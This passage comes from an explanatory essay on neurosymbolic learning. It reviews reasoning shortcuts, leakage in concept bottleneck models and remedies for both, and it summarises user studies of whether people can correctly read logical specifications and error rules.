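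Larger tasks need software to do the count. A tool called countrss treats it as counting the solutions of a logical formula, and estimates the answer before anyone trains a network. It assumes that the network processes separate objects separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) instead examines whether the constraints allow exactly one mapping. It attributes shortcuts to symmetries, as in the driving rule, which treats `red_light` and `pedestrian` alike. Measuring shortcuts on realistic tasks is less settled. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) reports that a published definition gives different results on a mixed benchmark depending on how one translates the benchmark into the definition's terms.

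If there are no shortcuts, training on answers alone is enough, because any network that fits the answers perfectly must report the right attributes. This theorem assumes that the image determines the attributes and the attributes determine the answer. It also assumes that the program's answer is less certain when the network splits its probability between combinations of attributes that lead to different answers. The method of adding up probabilities meets this last requirement. But if even one shortcut exists, unlimited data of the same kind can't rule it out.

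Marconato and colleagues also review a guarantee for limited data. It applies when one network reads k items separately and k copies of one value always give a different answer from k copies of another. Sums of digits qualify because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on all differ, but the two-bit task doesn't because 00 and 11 both give "same". Under the guarantee, the error rate for attributes is at most on the order of the error rate for answers raised to the power 1/k. With 1% wrong answers, this bound is 0.10 for two items and 0.40 for five, before multiplying by a constant. A system whose answers are highly accurate could therefore still have many wrong symbols.

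### A shortcut that researchers could see

Nobody knows how common shortcuts are in real applications. Most documented cases come from benchmarks, and Richards and colleagues describe a particularly clear one. They used Pathfinder, a set of small pictures of dots and dashed curves, in which the task is to decide whether a path joins two dots. For each picture, the network predicted which of 1,024 pixels contained a dot and which of 1,984 neighbouring pairs of pixels were connected. A program then searched for a route.

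The symbolic models answered 72.7% and 73.4% of the questions correctly, about the same as an ordinary network's 72.6%. But when plotted, the dots and connections they reported didn't match the pictures. The models used the same small region in every image and switched a single dot on or off to produce "yes" or "no", so the neural network in each model was in effect answering the question, and the program only passed the answer on.

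The researchers make a good argument that this is a success for symbolic models. An ordinary network has no dots to plot, and the symbols made visible a problem that accuracy didn't. However, someone had to compare the symbols with the pictures, and a trace that gave the dot as the reason for an answer would have been false.

The symbolic models were also easier to attack. Tiny changes to the pixels cut their accuracy by 97% to 99%, compared with 71% for the ordinary network. Richards and colleagues connect this to the shortcut, but their other results make that less certain. Symbolic models also lost more accuracy than ordinary networks on leaves (68% to 79%, against 60%) and on spoken words, where they reported no shortcut.

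### What the remedies achieve

A small example from Marconato and colleagues makes it possible to compare remedies exactly. A network reads handwritten digits one at a time, and its training data consist of two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. There are ten ways to make 9 from two digits and six ways to make 5, so 60 readings fit the data and 59 of them are wrong. Counting in the same way for each remedy gives these totals:

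| Added to the two sums | Wrong readings that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 |
| The network must be able to redraw each digit from its value | 35 |
| A second task: is the first digit greater than the second? | 14 |
| A second task: what is the product? | 3 |
| Both extra tasks | 0 |
| Two more sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 |
| Attribute labels for the images of 5 and 3 | 0 |

In these two examples, swapping 4 with 5 changes neither the sum nor the product, so Marconato and colleagues are mistaken when they write that the two together leave only the correct reading. The comparison task rules out the swap because it depends on the order of the digits. An additional task helps only to the extent that it treats the confused attributes differently.

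Reconstruction, or redrawing the input from its symbols, prevents the network from merging two digits, because a shared symbol wouldn't indicate which one to draw, but it doesn't prevent the network from swapping them. It also requires a second network to do the drawing, and redrawing a street from a list of attributes is much harder than redrawing a digit.

The most direct remedy is to label the attributes. In the addition example, two labels are enough because the sums determine the other digits. In the worst case, however, people would have to label every combination of attributes, because a flexible network could learn the labelled combinations correctly and still get the others wrong. Another version needs fewer labels. People label a few typical examples of each attribute, and new images are classified by their similarity to these. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026)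 uses the example of two digits that add up to 10. Nine pairs of digits fit, and the right one can be identified by comparing the images with one labelled example of each digit. This works only if the network represents images with the same attribute similarly, which is more plausible for digits than for pedestrians.

The overview by Marconato and colleagues summarises which remedies removed all shortcuts in published tests. These are the results for the remedies discussed here:

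| Remedy | Main cost | Digit sums | Real driving images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute labels | People label the attributes | succeeded | failed |
| A few labelled examples per attribute | People choose and label typical examples | succeeded | failed |
| Several tasks | Correct answers for every task | succeeded | not tested |
| Reconstruction | A second network that redraws the input | succeeded | not tested |

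The full comparison covers ten remedies on four benchmarks, but 26 of the 40 combinations are untested. Four remedies were tested on the driving images, and none removed every shortcut. Some may still help considerably, because a remedy that removed nine shortcuts out of ten would count as a failure. But the evidence that remedies can remove every shortcut comes from tests on digits and drawn shapes.

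Background knowledge about how attributes relate to each other might replace some of the labels. In the experiments in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026), such knowledge helped only when it resolved an ambiguity that the answers had left open. The digit example supports a similar conclusion.

### Flagging doubtful symbols

When engineers can't remove a shortcut, they may still be able to identify which symbols it affects. A method called bears trains several networks on the same task and encourages them to use different attributes. For an image of a pedestrian, one network might output `pedestrian` and another `red_light`. Averaging their outputs gives 0.5 for each symbol, so the engineer knows not to trust either name. If all the networks give the same output for green lights, the average for `green_light` stays close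 to 0 or 1.

A single network that treats the attributes as independent can't represent this doubt properly. If it gave `pedestrian` and `red_light` a probability of 0.5 each, the chance of neither would be 0.25, so the program would give stopping a probability of only 0.75. Each of the separate networks in bears gives stopping a probability of 1, so their average does too.

According to Marconato and colleagues, BEARS flagged doubtful attributes better than other ways of estimating uncertainty, and five to ten networks were enough. NeSyDM, a later method, matched or improved on its results with one network of a more complex type. Neither method removes the shortcut, but both work without attribute labels and show where a few labels would help most. Even when the networks agree, they may all have learned the same wrong meaning.

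### Letting a pretrained model supply the symbols

Developers can also ask a vision-language model whether an attribute is present, instead of training a network to learn the attribute from final answers. This makes a simple swap less likely, since the model has already learned something about what pedestrians look like. However, in *Concept-RuleNet*, Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that language models often write rules about things the images don't show. One rule for recognising basophils, a type of white blood cell, required the "presence of allergic response", which isn't visible in a picture of a cell.

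In the system, a vision-language model first lists what it detects in some training images, and a language model then writes rules from that list. This reduced such absent symbols by up to 50% and raised accuracy by an average of 5% over earlier symbolic systems on five image datasets.

To apply a rule, a vision-language model scores each symbol in it, and the lowest score becomes the rule's score. The final answer is a weighted average of the best rule's score and an ordinary black-box prediction. In one example, the black box gives basophil a probability of 0.48 and the rules give it 0.95. With equal weights, the result would be about 0.72. A reader who sees only the rule would not see the black box's contribution to the decision.

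### Scores that carry more than their name

A correct attribute can still mislead a reader if its score contains additional information, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a concept bottleneck model gives `swept_wings` a score of 0.8 for fighters and 0.9 for airliners. Both have swept wings, so the attribute is correct for both. But the model's final step can use the difference in scores to tell them apart, and an engineer who reads the attributes won't see how.

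In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model's scores for the attribute "athletic performance" also carried information about the class that the model was about to predict. Early in training, the scores formed separate groups by class. A penalty for this leakage later reduced the class information while the model got better at detecting the attribute.

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) explains that leakage is more likely when the listed attributes don't fully describe the task. If the only attributes are wing shape and engine count, and two classes share both, the model can separate them only by encoding extra information in the attribute scores.

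Because a bottleneck model learns its final step, it can also learn wrong attributes and a wrong rule that compensate for each other. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a model must classify the sum of two digits as odd (1) or even (0). The training data include every combination of odd and even digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can learn to output 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, then subtract the second output from the first. This gives the right answer for all the training data, but for an even digit followed by an odd one it gives −1 instead of 1.

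### Does correcting an attribute correct the answer?

If a wrong attribute caused a wrong answer, replacing it with the true value should correct the answer. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested this on everyday photographs from ImageNet and bird pictures from CUB by adjusting the scores of the attributes that each image's labels listed as present.

| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers changed |
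|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.74% | 87.06% | 41.08% | 2.67% |
| CUB | 76.46% | 83.16% | 60.67% | 9.92% |

In a control, they shuffled the link between attribute names and scores while keeping the number of adjustments the same. They conclude that the benefit depends on matching the names to the right scores. This is good evidence that the names carry real meaning. Still, after the model received correct information, most of its wrong answers on ImageNet stayed wrong, and nearly one in ten of its right answers on CUB changed. An engineer can't assume that a wrong attribute is the whole reason for a wrong answer.

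*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tested false corrections as well as true ones. If a model relies on its attributes, true values should improve its performance and false values should worsen it. Models whose attributes better represented what they name, by the paper's measure, responded more strongly in both directions. The paper calls this responsiveness and cautions against treating it as a direct measure of leakage.

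*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) shows that several leaky models respond to corrections at least as well as models with very little leakage. It argues that leakage can be harmless if a correction doesn't erase the leaked information and if the information about each attribute is kept separate. The leaked information also keeps a model accurate when the list of attributes is incomplete. Models restricted to yes/no attributes leak little, but in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) they started with much lower accuracy and improved more slowly when only a few attributes were corrected.

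This defence is convincing if the goal is a model that people can steer, but weaker if the goal is to read the reasons for an answer, because the additional information influences the answer even though no named symbol represents it.

The correction test can't reveal a shortcut in a system with a fixed rule. If an engineer enters the true value of every attribute, the driving rule returns the right action whatever the network has learned. Correcting only some attributes can do harm. Given an image of a pedestrian, the swapped network outputs `red_light` and the car stops. If an engineer notices that there is no red light and corrects only that attribute, the program no longer has a reason to stop, and the car goes. To discover the swap, the engineer has to compare the network's uncorrected outputs for images of pedestrians and red lights with the images' labels.

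## Studies of whether people can use symbolic descriptions

An engineer can misread an error rule even if every symbol in it means what its name suggests. Readability is one of the three tests of transparency, and researchers usually infer it from a rule's short length, familiar words and single exact meaning in logic. Only experiments with people can show whether readers understand that meaning.

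### Claims of readability

Kricheli and colleagues call their error rules "explainable", and Collevati and colleagues call theirs "human-readable" and "highly interpretable". Neither group lists a test with users among its contributions. Xi and colleagues, whose rules delete labels automatically, left human validation for later.

For *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that describe temporal logic as interpretable, explainable or transparent. Of the 25 relevant papers, three cited research on people to support the claim, and none asked anyone other than its authors to interpret the formulas. User studies also seem rare in the wider field. The survey by Mättas and colleagues lists seven systems as representative of understandable neurosymbolic AI, but notes a user study for only one, a system that lets people correct a model's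 concepts and rules.

### Judging a robot by its formula

Siu and colleagues tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each person judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag, in which a robot must fetch a flag and bring it home without being caught by an opponent. A specification limited the routes the robot could take. It was written in signal temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to statements about measured quantities such as distance. Participants had to decide whether every permitted route would win, some permitted route would lose, or no route could satisfy the specification.

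In an invented example, a specification requires the robot to stay at least two squares away from opponents for the first 20 steps and to bring the flag home within 30. A reader can easily imagine a winning route that meets both requirements. But the specification also permits a route that runs into an opponent at step 25, so the right answer is that the robot may lose.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so someone who always gave that answer would have scored about 50%. Participants did well on the specifications that guaranteed a win and badly on those that permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that many participants stopped looking once they had found one winning route.

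The researchers showed participants the specifications as raw formulas, indented English text and decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format didn't significantly affect their accuracy, so forgotten symbols can't fully explain the low scores. The length and nesting of the formulas had no significant effect either, although the longest formula had only 49 symbols. Familiarity with formal methods helped slightly (its correlation with the score was 0.28), but participants familiar with them were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

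Earlier experiments, which Siu and colleagues summarise, tested only people with some training. Students in a course on the specification language Z recognised its symbols 89% of the time, but correctly interpreted logical implications only 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time. In a study of another temporal logic, people judged whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. They scored higher than the capture-the-flag participants, but they too were better at recognising when the formula was satisfied than when it wasn't.

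Error rules are usually shorter than these specifications and have no symbols for time, so people may well read them more accurately, but the same bias could still mislead them. For example, a reader of the car rule may picture a Dodge that the network labelled both toyota and us, conclude that the rule works, and never consider a real Toyota that the network assigned to the wrong country.

### Working through examples

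In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgement with active learning, in which students work on a problem instead of only reading about it. All 55 participants received a tutorial and practice questions. Four thought aloud for the researchers, who analysed their results separately, and the rest formed three groups.

One group only read the specifications. Another had to draw routes before answering, either three winning routes to support the answer that the robot always wins or one losing route to support the answer that it may lose. The last group did the same, but a program rejected any route that broke the specification.

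| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers, but the differences between the groups were not significant. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had evidently given up, which left 13 to 15 in each group. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of ten percentage points. It also lasted a single session, while much of the evidence for active learning comes from semester-long courses. Even so, as the researchers point out, an accuracy of 60% to 70% would be unacceptable for most real uses.

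The drawings show that people could follow a specification and still misjudge it. Without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the specification. When a specification permitted a loss, people who wrongly called it safe were more likely to have drawn permitted routes than people who correctly called it unsafe. Some participants evidently understood the constraints but missed the losing route, while others based the right answer on a forbidden route.

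*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports a better result on an easier task. It tested ASQ-IT, a system in which people enter temporal-logic queries and watch clips of an agent behaving in ways that match. Participants with no training in logic could express behaviour as queries and understand the output. In one task, they read a description of behaviour and picked the matching query from four. This requires knowing what a formula describes, but not working out every behaviour it permits. Participants could also keep using the system while they answered.

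### What slows readers down

Most error rules resemble those studied in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Each line paired conditions with a result, such as which foods an alien wants when it is raining and the alien is grumpy. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could use prior knowledge. One version of the story was about recipes and another was about medicines.

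They recruited 900 people online but analysed only 367, mainly because the rest had failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already use such rules. The researchers varied one aspect of the rules at a time and estimated how many seconds each change added to a correct answer:

| Change | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each result | 2.4 | 1.6 |
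| One more newly defined concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Definitions written out in each line instead of replaced by a name | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The two changes involving defined concepts had significant effects in both stories, while repetition had no significant effect in either. None of the changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, which they think led people to spend more time on harder rules instead of making more mistakes.

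The type of question also mattered. In the experiment on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to work out whether changing one observation would change the verdict than to apply the rules directly. They also made significantly more mistakes on these what-if questions. An engineer asks this kind of question when trying to find out whether a label would still be wrong in better weather.

For error rules, the vocabulary may therefore burden readers more than the length. The bus rule in the earlier example has only two conditions, but its reader must know what `car_net` and `too_fast` stand for. The rule might be quicker to read if it included "speed above 60 km/h" instead of a name with a separate definition. Each named concept appeared only twice in the experiment, so this could change when a concept recurs many times. The longest rule sets had ten lines, so the results also don't show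 how people would cope with the 408 rules that FastLAS produced for photographs.

### Describing failures from pictures

Some tools only collect images on which a model fails and leave the user to describe what they have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people do this. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 photographs. The photographs in each group showed the same kind of object, such as a giraffe or broccoli, which a neural network had often failed to detect.

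The groups came from the slice-discovery tools Domino and PlaneSpot or were random samples of the network's failures. The students wrote the descriptions themselves, so the study tested Domino only on how it groups images. For each group, they described a type of image on which they expected the network to do badly. The researchers then looked for other images that fitted the description. They counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was more than 20 percentage points lower than on typical images of the object.

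| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Images in the group that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random failures | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino's advantage over random failures was statistically significant. The percentages cover 136 of the 180 descriptions, because the researchers found too few matching images for the others. The percentages may also be somewhat high, because the comparison group was the 100 images that CLIP, the image-and-text model, rated most similar to "a photo of" the object. These are probably easier than average, which would make other groups look worse. This would affect all three sources, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

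Students found the groups from both tools easier to describe than random failures, but descriptions that fitted their group well were no more likely to be correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of a group's 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the tools' groups. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the tools are designed to select failures, so students see few of the similar images that the network got right.

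The students also disagreed with one another. Three of them described each group. For groups from the tools, all three descriptions were equivalent in only a quarter of cases and all different in 30%. A logical rule would at least give every reader the same statement to start from, but the experiment didn't include rules, so it can't show whether they would help readers predict the network's failures better.

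### Translating logic into plain language

If people struggle with formulas, language models could explain them. Ai, Langer and colleagues tried this in *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2025), with programs from inductive logic programming, the method Collevati and colleagues used to describe slices. The programs choose the best test for finding a single fault in an electrical circuit. Suppose eight parts could be faulty. A test that divides them four and four always leaves four possibilities, while one that divides them one and seven usually leaves seven. On the researchers' measure of expected information, the even split scores 1 and the uneven split 0.54.

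The analysis covered 144 people. Forty learned from practice problems with feedback, 62 also read explanations by language models, and 42 read short explanations by experts instead. Ai and colleagues define the effect of an explanation like this:

`effect = average score with the explanation − average score without it`

In the main analysis, the three groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related tasks (finding a blockage in water pipes and searching an ordered list). Yet language models had rated this kind of machine-written explanation highly. In two other domains, they preferred such explanations to simpler, hand-made ones that had helped people in earlier studies. A high rating from a language model is therefore poor evidence that an explanation will help a person.

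In a further analysis of only the people who had done well on their first problem, the short expert explanations did improve results on circuits. Ai and colleagues describe this finding as exploratory. They divided the participants in several ways, which makes chance findings more likely, so the finding needs to be tested in a new experiment.

*From Regulation to Requirements* (2026), which tested an automated system that derives software requirements from regulations, reported more favourable results with professional readers. After 25 practitioners read plain-language explanations, their average rating of their own comprehension rose from 3.29 to 4.17, and the rate at which they identified concerns about the requirements rose from 40.0% to 59.2%. The rise in concerns identified is better evidence than the ratings, because identifying a concern takes more than a feeling of understanding.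 But the same people answered before and after, so some of the improvement may have come from reading the requirements a second time.

In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), people who specified how objects should be arranged often left out requirements when they used ordinary language and made mistakes when they used a formal language. Inferring the specification from arrangements they had made worked better than having them write it in the formal language. An engineer who wants to add a condition to an error rule might likewise do better by picking example images than by writing logic.

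*Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (2026) reviews the compromise of restricting the words and grammar of ordinary language, for example with sentence templates. The car rule could then read, "The label toyota is wrong if the network also returned the label us." A program could convert such a sentence into logic and back. The sentence is less intimidating than the formula, but this may not be enough, since replacing the symbols with English text did not make Siu and colleagues' participants more accurate.

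### Different abilities need different tests

An engineer might want to understand an error rule, predict the model's next error, decide when to rely on the model, or repair it. Each of these needs its own test. For the bus rule, the tests might look like this:

| Ability | Possible test question | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the rule | Does the rule apply to this GPS track? | Lage and colleagues, with rules about aliens |
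| Predicting errors | On which new tracks will the label bus be wrong? | Johnson and colleagues, with groups of images |
| Deciding when to rely on the model | Would you accept this bus label without checking it? | None of those described here |
| Repairing the model | Which new training data would you collect? | None with independent users |

Collevati and colleagues used rules to help repair networks, but they chose the rules and the new data themselves, so their success doesn't show that another engineer would have drawn the same conclusions.

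People can also be good at one of these tasks and bad at another. Someone who applies the bus rule perfectly may still trust the network too much, because the rule misses almost half of the wrong labels. Lage and colleagues cite a study of medical decision support that gives some reason to worry about this. Very detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much. Short explanations or none prevented this overreliance but reduced trust. An engineer can also repair a network without being able to predict its errors. It may be enough to read "utility bike" in a rule and generate more pictures of utility bikes.

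A direct test would give some engineers an error rule, others the same content in a plain sentence, and others a sample of the network's mistakes. All of them would then predict which of the network's labels on new images are wrong. A control group given none of these would show how much people can guess from the images alone.

### Programs as readers

Poor results with people matter less if a symbolic description is mainly for use by another program. Programs already commonly use such rules to delete labels, retrain networks and generate new training images. In Hurley and colleagues' experiment, people in the feedback group found the specifications hard to judge, but a checking program used the same specifications to reject 108 of the 506 routes those people drew.

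A program can audit symbolic descriptions by applying a rule to new data, counting its exceptions, recording which rule deleted which label, and finding rules that contradict each other. Mättas and colleagues add that what these checks guarantee depends on the property specified, the assumptions made about the environment, and the parts of the system checked. They warn that a well-formed rule can support a wrong conclusion. A program can confirm that every image labeled toyota and us lost its toyota label, but it cannot confirm that the car was a Dodge.

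The argument does not show that people can understand symbolic descriptions. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification is what people need. Programs can do much of the verification, but Hurley and colleagues call validation "an inherently human-centered process". For instance, a program would enforce the earlier rule about pedestrians on the street even where people do cross.

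A program can also audit a threshold on an error score as easily as a threshold on speed. The argument that programs can read error rules therefore supports writing the rules in formal notation, but not using the human vocabulary that is supposed to make them transparent.

A specification no longer has to be in formal notation for a machine to read it. In *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026), language models checked software against specifications written in ordinary language. These specifications could greatly increase the share of real faults the models found when the relevant facts were spread across several parts of a program. But the precision of the checks depended on the model, and the paper concludes that plain-language specifications do not replace formal ones.

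Programs could also help people read rules critically. Hurley and colleagues suggest automatically showing users routes that barely satisfy a specification, and Johnson and colleagues suggest showing them images that contradict their description of a failure. For the car rule, the program would show real Toyotas that have both labels next to the misclassified Dodges. This might counteract the tendency to look only for confirming examples, but neither group has tested its suggestion.
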